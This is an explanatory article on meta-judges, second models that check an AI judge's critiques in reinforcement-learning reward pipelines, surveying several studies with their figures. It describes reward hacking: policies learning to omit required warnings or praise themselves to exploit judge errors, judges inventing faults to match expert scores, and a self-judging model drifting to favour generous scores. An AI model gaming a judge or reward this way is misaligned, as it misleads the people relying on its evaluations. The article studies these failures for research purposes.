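# Meta-judges: using a second model to check an AI judge, and where the checking has to stop

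## What a meta-judge is and why anyone adds one

A meta-judge is a language model that evaluates another language model's evaluations. It builds on the common practice in AI development of using one model to grade another's answers. Developers use the grades to compare systems and to train them through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, and people cannot read every answer that a training run produces. A second model therefore does the grading, and its mistakes affect what the trained model learns.

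### How a wrong score turns into behaviour

Suppose a patient asks about a new drug, and the marking scheme requires the answer to give the usual dose and warn against alcohol. The *policy*, the model in training, gives the dose but omits the warning. The *judge*, a model that reads the question and the answer, writes two sentences about how clearly the answer covers dosage and marks the requirement as met. That mark becomes the reward. The training procedure has no other information about the answer, so it makes the policy more likely to give similar answers that omit the warning.

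The example is invented, but the mistake is common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using a judge that credited each rubric item it thought an answer met. They had three stronger models from different companies check those credits. Across four training runs, they collected 53,447 credits that all three models rejected. In about a third of these, the item asked for two things and the judge had credited an answer that provided only one.

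The judge's *verdict* is the score or preference it gives, and its *critique* is the written reasoning behind the verdict. Some judges output only a number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, contrast these with the *generative reward model*, which writes a critique and takes its score from it. A critique gives a checker something to read. A generative model that grades the same answer twice can also write two different critiques and reach two different scores.

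A judge can pass a bad answer, as with the missing warning, or report a fault that is not there. The first error is a *false acceptance* and the second is a *false alarm*. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as their weak judge. Measured against the majority of the three stronger models, it wrongly credited 10.3% of medical items and wrongly refused 6.8%; in science it wrongly credited 19.8%. GPT-5 wrongly credited a little over 4% in both subjects. False alarms waste training by withholding reward from good answers, but false acceptances do more harm because each one makes the model being trained more likely to give similar bad answers.

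When this goes on long enough, the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. *RubricArmor* (2026) credits the finding to Leo Gao and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that training past a certain point on a learned reward lowers the score from a more trustworthy reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern with their weak judge, whose reward climbed steeply while the reward from the stronger models levelled off. Early in training, the stronger models rejected 39% of the medical items for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. On HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

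Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Over-optimisation then means that training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or drops. They produced this deliberately with a judge that added a bonus whenever an answer praised itself, and the policy learned to praise itself. On HealthBench, their model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. The damage comes from biases that only some answers trigger. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant and cannot make true quality fall while the judge's score rises.

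Training a judge on expert scores helps with its verdicts but leaves its critiques unsupervised. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a judge of mathematical proofs. When a proof was flawed, the judge could earn full reward by predicting the expert's score while inventing the faults. Comparing scores would not reveal the false critique, so a person or another model has to read it.

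### What a meta-judge reads and what it returns

A judge reads a prompt and one or more answers, and evaluates the answers. A meta-judge also reads the judge's critique and verdict, and evaluates the judgement. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a January 2026 survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, makes the same distinction. Meta-judges vary widely in what they output. Liu and colleagues use a *meta reward model*, which returns a single number for the quality of a critique. Other meta-judges compare two judgements of the same answer and pick the better one. The *meta-verifier* of Shao and colleagues checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the judge's score, writes down the problems it finds, and rates the critique 0, 0.5 or 1.

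Developers have put such models to three uses. One is to filter verdicts when the judge runs, without changing the judge itself. Liu and colleagues have their judge write up to 32 critiques of the same set of answers. The meta reward model then ranks the critiques, and only the better half count in the vote that sets the final score.

A meta-judge can also help set the judge's reward during training. Shao and colleagues calculate this reward by multiplying three quantities: whether the critique has the right format, how close its score comes to the expert's, and the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. A critique that the meta-verifier rates 0 therefore earns nothing, however accurate its score. This keeps the judge from being rewarded for supporting an accurate score with invented faults, provided that the meta-verifier recognises them.

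The remaining use is to label new data. As a policy improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues had the judge analyse each new proof several times. The meta-verifier then checked each analysis that reported a fault several times, and the majority decided whether the analysis was valid. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported fault, the proof was labelled correct. All other proofs were sent to human experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

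The harm from a meta-judge's mistake depends on how its output is used. A bad filtering decision spoils one verdict. A bad reward changes the judge, and a bad label enters the training data for later judges, where perhaps nobody will look at it again.

A meta-judge has a narrower job than a second judge, because it only checks the first judge's claims. If the claim is that step four divides by zero, the meta-judge checks step four. A second judge reads the prompt and the answer without seeing the first judge's reasoning, then returns its own verdict. If the two judges disagree, the developer learns that one of them is wrong but not which. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a fault someone has already identified is easier than finding one from scratch, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples.

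This narrowness is a drawback when a critique reports no faults, because the meta-judge then has little to check. In the labelling procedure above, only analyses that report a fault go to the meta-verifier, so it throws out false alarms, while the protection against false acceptance comes from running the judge many times. The distinction between the two kinds of checker is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Silva and colleagues describe a design by Chiyu Ma and colleagues in which the meta-judge reads a pool of judgements and then writes a final verdict itself.

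### Where the idea came from

Meta-judging developed directly from a method in which a model grades its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues took Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five with a short justification. They trained it to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues noted as a possible factor.

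The cycle added pairs of answers to the training data but no new examples of good and bad grading. The agreement between the model's grading and human rankings still rose slightly, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, treated the lack of grading examples as a gap. It hypothesised that a model soon stops improving its answers, or begins to exploit the reward, if its judging does not improve too. The paper therefore gave the model a third role, "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge", in which it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and says which applies the marking scheme more accurately. The winning and losing judgements then become training data for the judge.

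By the time Silva and colleagues wrote their survey, there were several other designs. Yuran Li and colleagues have a group of models score each judgement against a rubric, by vote, weighted average or discussion, and discard judgements that score below a threshold. They report a gain of more than 15% in precision on JudgeBench, a test set for judges, though from only 350 judgements. Prapti Trivedi and colleagues have a judge write several judgements of the same item and train it to prefer the better ones, which they identify using known correct scores, a majority vote or a meta-judge. Ma and colleagues ran bias tests on a meta-judge over a pool of judges. It was about as consistent as a strong single judge and showed somewhat less bias towards whichever answer came first, a modest improvement for running several models instead of one.

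Later work has focused more on the judge's critique and on the reasons people give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a judge for its individual reasons as well as its verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts the key points from a small set of human-written critiques and trains a checker to test whether a judge's critique covers them correctly.

Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking models has limited value, because the models have similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks consistency rather than truth. They also list the approach's cost and its sensitivity to prompt wording as drawbacks.

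### Independent error, shared error and the regress

The strength of that objection depends on the kind of mistake. An *independent error* is one that another sample or another model would probably not repeat. Suppose a judge grades the same answer eleven times and misreads a sentence in two of its critiques. The other nine scores outweigh those two, and a meta-judge that reads the faulty critiques has a good chance of noticing the misreading.

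A *shared error* is a mistake that the judge and the meta-judge both make on the same item. Suppose a long, fluent answer contains a wrong dose. A judge that favours length praises the answer in a long critique, which the meta-judge approves because it favours length too. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge preferred long answers and the meta-judge preferred long judgements, so the researchers had to add a length filter at each level.

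In the sum above, noise is independent error, which repeated sampling averages away. Resampling the same judge doesn't remove bias, but a meta-judge can catch mistakes caused by a bias it doesn't share, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose a judge passes ten bad answers out of a hundred. A meta-judge that misses a tenth of those mistakes lets one bad answer through, while one that makes the same ten mistakes lets all ten through with a second approval.

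Measurements on panels of judges suggest that AI judges often make mistakes on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, and they found stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. The judges in these panels vote on answers, whereas a meta-judge reads another judge's critique. Reading the critique closely might help it avoid some of the shared mistakes, or might lead it to make more of them, and the panel results don't show which.

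Adding a meta-judge starts a regress, because any reason to check the judge is also a reason to check the meta-judge. Both are language models, and both have biases that nobody has fully listed. Once the meta-judge's score becomes part of the judge's reward, the judge's training can exploit errors in that score, just as the policy's training exploits errors in the judge's score. A third model could check the meta-judge, but it would need checking for the same reasons. Researchers had proposed such chains of models, including recursive reward modelling, before anyone used the word meta-judge. A chain made only of models never reaches someone who knows the answer, so at some level it needs an *anchor*, a source of correctness from outside the chain such as an expert's label, a test or a proof checker. The meta-verifier of Shao and colleagues has one, since it was trained on critiques that mathematicians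 had scored. Mahmoud and colleagues needed a standard for deciding when their judge's credits were wrong. They used three more models, compared those models with human graders, and declined to call the result ground truth.

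## Filtering sampled critiques with a meta reward model

The least intrusive way to use a meta-judge is to leave the judge unchanged and discard some of its critiques. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, did this. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is a generative reward model trained from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Their meta reward model starts from the same Gemma model but outputs only a number. A developer could instead use the filter's computing to sample more critiques, so the filter has to work better than extra sampling as well as a single critique.

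### From one critique to a vote

Given a question and its candidate answers, the judge first writes *principles*, which are weighted criteria for that question. For one programming question, it gave 40% to correctness and 10% to efficiency. It then assesses each answer against the principles and finally gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a short program extracts.

Because the principles and scores vary from run to run, Liu and colleagues run the judge k times, shuffling the answers before each run so that a preference for whichever answer comes first does not build up. If S(i,j) is the score of answer i in run j, then

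total(i) = S(i,1) + S(i,2) + … + S(i,k)

and the answer with the highest total wins.

Summing the scores evens out occasional misreadings and makes the scale finer. One run allows ten possible scores, while 32 runs give totals from 32 to 320, so answers tie less often. *CE-RM* (2026), which describes a smaller judge that averages its scores without a filter, reports the clearest gains from averaging on tests with no special rule for ties. More runs help only if the scores vary. Liu and colleagues also tested a model that writes a critique and then produces its score through a separate numerical output. Its critiques changed a good deal from run to run but its scores hardly did, and eight runs raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM.

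The filter comes in before the sum. For each run, the meta reward model receives the question, the answers and the judge's principles and critique, and returns a meta score. Liu and colleagues rank the runs by meta score and keep the top k_meta, by default half of them. If T is the set of runs they keep, then

filtered total(i) = sum of S(i,j) over the runs j in T

Suppose the judge compares answers A and B four times:

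| Run | Score for A | Score for B | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.3 |

Two runs favour each answer, but the runs that favour B do so by wider margins, so B wins 26 to 20 when the scores are simply summed. With k_meta set to 2, the filter keeps runs 1 and 3, and A wins 13 to 10.

If A is the better answer, the filter has corrected the vote. But if the meta scores were reversed, so that runs 2 and 4 ranked highest, B would win by 16 to 7, and the filter would have turned a narrow win for the wrong answer into a wide one. If B is the better answer, the original meta scores have overturned a correct vote. Filtering helps only when the meta scores favour correct verdicts, and nothing in the procedure shows whether they do.

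### What the filter learns

Liu and colleagues train the meta reward model on critiques of answers for which they already know the preferred one. A critique gets the label 1 if its scores put the preferred answer strictly ahead of all the others, and 0 otherwise. For a question with a single answer, the judge scores the answer 0 or 1, and the critique gets the label 1 if that score matches the known one. The training minimises binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

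loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p is the model's predicted probability that y is 1. The loss is small when p is high for critiques with correct verdicts and low for the rest, and it grows steeply as p approaches the wrong label.

Some of the training critiques come from an older DeepSeek model and the rest from the judge the filter will be used with, so that the training data resembles the critiques it will have to filter. Liu and colleagues left out critiques that a model wrote after being told the preferred answer, because they had noticed that these sometimes give the conclusion without the reasoning, especially on reasoning problems.

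One worked example applies the filter to critiques of two short JavaScript programs that differ in one line. The second program is correct, and the first adds an extra term. In one run, the judge wrongly found a mistake in both and scored each 8. In two others, it identified the faulty program and scored the correct one higher, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The meta score was −15.8 for the tie, and 1.3 and 1.7 for the other two. If these are log-odds, as the training loss suggests, the meta reward model gave the tie about one chance in seven million of being correct and the others about 80%.

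The tie's score is extreme because a tie can never put the preferred answer strictly ahead, so it always gets the label 0. The meta reward model can easily learn to reject ties, but this has little effect on the final verdict. A tied run adds the same amount to both totals, and in this case the correct program wins by seven points with or without it. When there are only two answers, the filter improves a vote by discarding runs that favour the wrong one.

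The label also ignores the critique's reasoning, so a critique that supports a correct verdict with an invented fault still gets a 1. Shao and colleagues found the same weakness in training on expert scores alone. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also describes it in training critics of mathematical answers, where a critic that guesses between right and wrong has a 50% chance of being correct.

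The meta reward model also receives the question and the answers as input. It could therefore predict which answer is better, check whether the critique's scores agree, and achieve a low training loss while making little use of the critique's argument. A high meta score is best understood as a prediction that the verdict is correct. Preference data also contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined some of the judge's apparent errors by hand and disagreed with the benchmark's label in a few cases.

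### Filtering compared with more sampling

Liu and colleagues tested the system on four sets of answers with known preferences. Reward Bench covers chat, safety and reasoning. One part of PPE has preferences from crowds of users, and the other has answers that a program or an answer key can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its questions have more than two answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method picked the best answer. The last row is a baseline they trained from the same Gemma model to score answers without writing a critique.

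| Method | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled critique | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 critiques, all summed | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 8 critiques, best 4 summed | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 critiques, all summed | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32 critiques, best 16 summed | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
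| 32 critiques, best 8 summed | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 32 critiques, best 1 only | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Scalar baseline, no critique | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Filtering 8 critiques raises the overall score by 1.4 points, to 72.0, while going from 8 critiques to 32 without a filter raises it by 0.4, to 71.0. Running the filter takes far less computing than writing a critique because it produces only one number, but a developer has to train a second 27-billion-parameter model and keep it available. On Reward Bench, the 8 filtered critiques also beat a single critique from a 671-billion-parameter version of the judge, by 89.8 to 88.4, although the larger version had much less training as a judge.

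The advantage doesn't hold on every test. On RMB, filtering 8 critiques lowers accuracy from 69.5 to 68.8, below the 69.0 that the judge reaches with one critique and no randomness. PPE Correctness combines five kinds of task, and with 32 critiques the filter improves them very unequally:

| Task | All 32 summed | Best 16 summed | Scalar baseline | One critique with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
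| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 69.4 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 97.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.0 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 49.9 | 50.8 | 68.8 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.0 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 75.9 |

Nearly two thirds of the filter's gain on PPE Correctness comes from IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a length limit. The gain on MATH is 0.6 points. On programming, the judge scores about 50 both before and after filtering, the same as guessing between two answers.

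The last column shows the judge's accuracy when Liu and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each question. Using a single critique, it then picked the better answer 91.6% of the time on average, while no version of the filter exceeded 65.2%. The reference answer is an anchor in the sense used earlier, and where a developer has one, it improves accuracy far more than a filter does. It helps least on IFEval, perhaps because many different answers can obey the same instruction and one example is little help in judging the others.

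All of these tests use fixed sets of answers, and Liu and colleagues left training a policy on the filtered reward to future work. A policy in training may find answers that mislead both the judge and the filter. Even if it doesn't, better accuracy on a fixed set may not carry over to training. *CE-RM* cites earlier findings of a gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in reinforcement learning. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judges that gave ratings trained better policies than judges that gave true-or-false verdicts, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique also generally trained the best policies, although they were not uniformly more accurate. The 1.8 points that the filter adds with 32 critiques are therefore weak evidence that it would train a better policy.

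### Letting the filter choose alone

With k_meta set to 1, the meta reward model picks one critique out of 32, so there is no vote. PPE Correctness rises to 65.2, the best result for any setting of the filter, while RMB falls from 69.7 to 65.2. The fall could come from relying too much on the filter, because picking the top item from a large pool favours critiques that the meta reward model overrates, much as training a policy favours answers that a judge overrates.

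On RMB, the filter's first choice scores 65.2, slightly above the 64.4 for one randomly sampled critique, so the filter shows no sign of having picked unusually bad critiques. This suggests that the loss comes mostly from giving up the vote, which by itself had raised RMB from 64.4 to 69.7. On PPE Correctness, summing 32 critiques had added less than a point, so giving up the vote had little effect, and the filter's choice beat a random critique by 5.7 points.

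Part of the fall on RMB could come from less precise scores, since using only one critique brings back the ten-point scale and its ties. However, the filter has learned to reject critiques with ties for first place, so its top choice should seldom contain one. Keeping half the critiques gives the best overall result and keeping a quarter is almost as good, so a developer probably doesn't need to tune the setting closely as long as some voting remains.

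### Does the filter help because it makes different mistakes?

The baseline scalar reward model scores nearly seven points higher than the critique-writing judge on PPE Correctness but about eleven points lower on RMB. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may pick up hidden features of reasoning problems, whereas a judge that writes critiques has to reason well enough to examine each answer. The meta reward model is also scalar, so the filter may help because its mistakes differ from the judge's, though their experiments do not test this directly.

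The results partly fit. As the filter keeps fewer critiques, the scores on PPE Correctness and RMB move towards those of the scalar baseline, up on one and down on the other. The parts of Reward Bench show a similar pattern. With 32 critiques, filtering raises the score on the harder chat questions from 81.8 to 85.7 and on reasoning from 86.9 to 91.0, but lowers it on safety from 90.0 to 89.5. Two scalar models that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison scored between 86 and 92 on the harder chat questions and reasoning, but only 52 and 76 on safety.

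Programming does not fit the pattern neatly, because the scalar baseline reaches 68.8 there but the filter raises the judge's score by less than a point. The meta reward model may not have learned to assess code as well as the baseline does, since it was trained on critiques rather than bare answers. The judge may also have made the same mistake in most of its runs, which would leave the filter few correct verdicts to choose from. Counting how often at least one of the 32 critiques favoured the correct program would help to separate these explanations. IFEval does not fit neatly either, since the filtered vote scores 70.4 and the scalar baseline only 66.0.

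The filter and the judge also both began as Gemma 2 27B, so their errors may be correlated. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) gives a similar warning about a judge and a meta-judge from one model family, whose errors it calls "plausibly correlated". *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports using models that make different errors, based on the related task of choosing among candidate answers to a problem. Letting independently trained models choose beat a vote among one model's own answers on all five benchmarks, with a margin of 20 points on a set of competition mathematics problems with 12 candidates.

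To test the hypothesis directly, one could add the scalar baseline's scores to the judge's vote and leave the critiques unfiltered. If that worked as well as the filter, the benefit would come from a second opinion on the answers, and having a model read the critiques would add little.

### Prompted panels that select judgements

A developer can also filter judgements without training a model, by asking existing models to grade each one. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the correct choice is known. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair. Other models, or GPT-4o-mini itself, then scored the judgement from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical soundness and fairness. GPT-4 had expanded the criteria from a basic version written by humans and set their weights. Li and colleagues kept a judgement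 only if its weighted score exceeded 4.5.

Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of the kept verdicts that were correct. It was 61.7% before filtering and 68.9% when GPT-4o-mini checked its own judgements with a one-sentence instruction. A panel of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, reaching 77.3% with a majority vote and 75.6% with averaged scores. Precision was 72.6% when the models discussed the judgement first, and Li and colleagues suspect that discussion made the models' opinions converge. Adding a third model to the discussion lowered precision slightly, and adding an extra model to summarise it lowered precision to 65.4%.

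These gains are harder to interpret than those of DeepSeek's filter. Each pair had only one judgement, so discarding it left the pair without a verdict. On a panel of two models, a "majority vote" requires both to approve. A stricter filter usually raises precision but leaves more pairs undecided, and precision does not count the correct verdicts that the filter discards.

The published percentages allow an estimate of that loss for the 154 knowledge questions. The judge was right on 96 of them, and after the majority vote precision was 79.07%. Given those totals, only 34 correct out of 43 or 68 out of 86 produces that figure. The panel therefore kept at most 86 of the 154 verdicts and discarded at least 28 of the 96 correct ones. This loss doesn't show in the overall precision of 77.3%, which weights each subject by its original number of questions, not by the number of verdicts kept. Li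 and colleagues chose the two panel members based on their results on the same 350 judgements, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

The grading method also affects the filter's precision. When Li and colleagues asked a single model whether a judgement was correct or wrong, precision was 61.6% to 63.4%, hardly better than with no filter. Scoring judgements on separate criteria and keeping only those above a high threshold gave a precision of 63.8% to 70.2%, depending on the model and the length of the instructions.

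A weak judge gained almost nothing from checking itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was correct on 50.3% of the pairs, about what guessing would give, and its own filtering raised precision to 51.8%. With GPT-4o as the filter, precision reached 67.8%, though part of that difference may come from the more detailed criteria GPT-4o received. A developer who can afford GPT-4o as a filter could also have it judge the pairs directly and get a verdict on every pair, so a buyer would want to see the two approaches compared.

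A panel can avoid leaving questions undecided if it has several judgements to choose from. In one version of the design in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a meta-judge picks the best of several judges' judgements, so every question gets a verdict. DeepSeek's filter also gives every question a verdict, because it samples one judge many times and always keeps a fixed number of critiques.

### Filtering critiques before training

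Several later designs filter the critiques used to train a model. Discarding an item does less harm at this stage, because a training set can lose examples, while a judge in use has to return a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) has a teacher model write example judgements for training a judge. It discards any example whose verdict disagrees with the known label or whose quotations from the answers are not word for word. An ordinary program can check the quotations, so that part of the filter cannot share a language model's biases. However, it catches only misquotations, and a critique can quote an answer accurately and still misjudge it.

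*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tests whether a critique is useful. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises the answer using the critique. The critique enters the training set only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance. The second check is needed because the stronger model may correct its answer without any help from a vague or irrelevant critique. The first check limits the method to questions where a correct answer can be recognised.

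*DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to human preferences, where no answer key exists. It pairs a scalar reward model with a generative one and rewards the generative model's reasoning for its effect on response quality, without checking whether the reasoning is correct. This removes the need to verify each critique, but a critique that gives a false reason can still earn a reward if the response improves.

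## One model as answerer, judge and meta-judge

DeepSeek's filter leaves the judge unchanged, whereas *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a meta-judge's choices to train the judge. The answerer, judge and meta-judge are all the same model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a different prompt for each role. Training it for one role therefore changes how it performs the other two.

The method uses human labels before the loop begins, although the researchers call it unsupervised. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it on grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people ranked answers. They added no human labels after that. A larger Llama model had written the 20,000 prompts, and the researchers used 5,000 of them in each of four rounds.

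### From eleven judgements to one training pair

In each round, the model writes 7 answers to every prompt and judges each answer 11 times. Each judgement ends in a score out of 5, and an answer's reward is the average of its valid scores. One round produces up to 35,000 answers and 385,000 judgements.

These feed into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would make answers longer every round, because the judge favours length. The researchers therefore set a cutoff near the top score:

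cutoff = (1 − ρ) · highest score + ρ · lowest score

The method selects the shortest answer above the cutoff as the preferred one and the longest answer from a matching band at the bottom as the rejected one. With ρ at 0.4 and scores between 3.8 and 4.8, every answer above 4.4 counts as equally good.

A second set of pairs trains the judge. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, for up to 110 comparisons per prompt.

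The researchers also weight the wins by position. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. B(m,n) is the weighted total of judgement m's wins over judgement n. Each judgement then gets an Elo score ε, a type of rating familiar from chess, based on the model

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ε_m − ε_n))

The Elo scores maximise the sum of B(m,n) · log P(m beats n) over all pairs. The judgement with the highest Elo score becomes the preferred text for DPO, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected text.

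Showing each pair of judgements in both orders protects against a preference for whichever comes first. A meta-judge that always chose the first judgement would give each judgement in the pair one win, and the two wins would cancel out. Swapping the order does not remove a preference for something in the judgement itself, such as its length or its score. The researchers dealt with length by dropping pairs in which the winning judgement was too long, but they had no similar correction for scores.

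### What the extra role gained

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the grader's preference for long answers, rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4% after four rounds. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. The table shows results for both versions by round, along with the judge's agreement with human rankings on separate Open Assistant prompts, all as percentages.

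| Stage | Win rate, judge trained | Win rate, judge not trained | Human agreement, judge trained | Human agreement, judge not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After grading examples | 25.47 | 25.47 | 63.20 | 63.20 |
| Round 1 | 27.85 | 26.93 | 57.73 | 63.04 |
| Round 2 | 32.66 | 30.38 | 66.64 | 64.14 |
| Round 3 | 35.45 | 34.87 | 63.35 | 60.23 |
| Round 4 | 39.44 | 35.49 | 62.96 | 61.48 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary self-rewarding loop. The meta-judge added only 0.6 points after three rounds and about 4 in the fourth, two rounds after judge training had ended. The versions with and without the meta-judge used different length settings in the fourth round, but this probably explains little of the gap, because a setting closer to the meta-judge version's raised the other version's score only to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1%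 with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with an uncertainty of about two points.

GPT-4 models graded both benchmarks, so some of the gain could reflect preferences that the trained model shares with its grader. But the model's agreement with human rankings peaked after the second round, then fell to slightly below its starting level. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers, on which it practised judging, had grown too different from the human-written answers in the test. The test had only 190 prompts, and agreement swung by nine points between the first two rounds, so the peak is weak evidence that the model's judging improved.

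### How a preference became a habit

In the first round, when two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63.04% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.68% of the time, almost the same result as a program that ignored the reasoning and always picked the higher score.

The meta-judge also chose the first judgement more often, with the rate rising from 43.92% of comparisons to 68.11%. The increase was largest when the two judgements gave the same score, from 47.79% to 87.75%. By the second round, the meta-judge was close to always choosing the judgement with the higher score, or the first judgement if the scores were equal.

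Suppose an answer deserves a 3. In 11 judgements, the model gives it a 3 six times, a 4 three times and a 5 twice. A meta-judge that favours high scores ranks a judgement that gave a 5 highest and one that gave a 3 lowest. DPO then makes the model more likely to write judgements like the one that gave a 5, although 3 was the correct score. Choosing the answer with the most varied scores makes this worse, because it supplies the training pairs whose scores differ most.

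The judge now gives more high scores, and the same weights also serve as the meta-judge. A model that has just been rewarded for writing generous judgements will probably also favour them when it compares two judgements. This would explain the jump from 63% to 98%, though the researchers did not test the cause. A separate meta-judge with fixed weights could still push the judge towards high scores, but training the judge could not strengthen the meta-judge's preference for them.

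The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. If every score rose by the same amount, the answers would keep their order and the policy would get the same training pairs. But the scale stops at 5, so scores bunch together near the top and the judge loses the ability to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly compensated with scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers.

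The researchers stopped training the model as a judge after the second round and trained only its answers in the last two. They report that position bias limited further improvement in the third round, and that rising scores made differences between answers harder to detect.

### Replacing the meta-judge with known labels

The preference for high scores also appeared in a model that had not been through this loop. In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) had a judge trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate its own judgements from 1 to 5, and it favoured judgements that gave higher scores. They concluded that their starting judge could not meta-judge. The preference may therefore begin as a weakness of small models that repeated training then strengthens.

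The judge's accuracy on Reward Bench was 68% before DPO. Training on pairs of judgements chosen by self-assessment left it at 68%, and pairs chosen by majority vote raised it to 72%. Pairs chosen by comparison with known scores raised it to 75% when the preferred and rejected scores differed by at least two points. Human annotators preferred the resulting judge's written reasons to the starting judge's in 55% of cases. The margin may be small because the known scores don't measure whether the reasons are right.

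Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, also used known labels to select training judgements, for a 32-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on judgements by GPT-4o that matched the known preference in both answer orders. For each question on which GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent, the model wrote six judgements, and the researchers used the known preference to separate the correct ones from the rest. DPO on pairs drawn from these two groups raised accuracy on Reward Bench from 87.7% to 92.7%. This training doesn't reward generous judging, because the judge chooses between two answers and an outside label determines whether the choice is correct. The method needs a labelled preference for every question, a requirement Meta-Rewarding was meant to avoid.

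### Checking the model against its earlier self

Consistency checks need no labels. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, had a model rank five answers to each prompt and compared the ranking with that of the model from the previous round. The consistency C is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss is then

loss = C · loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst over best)

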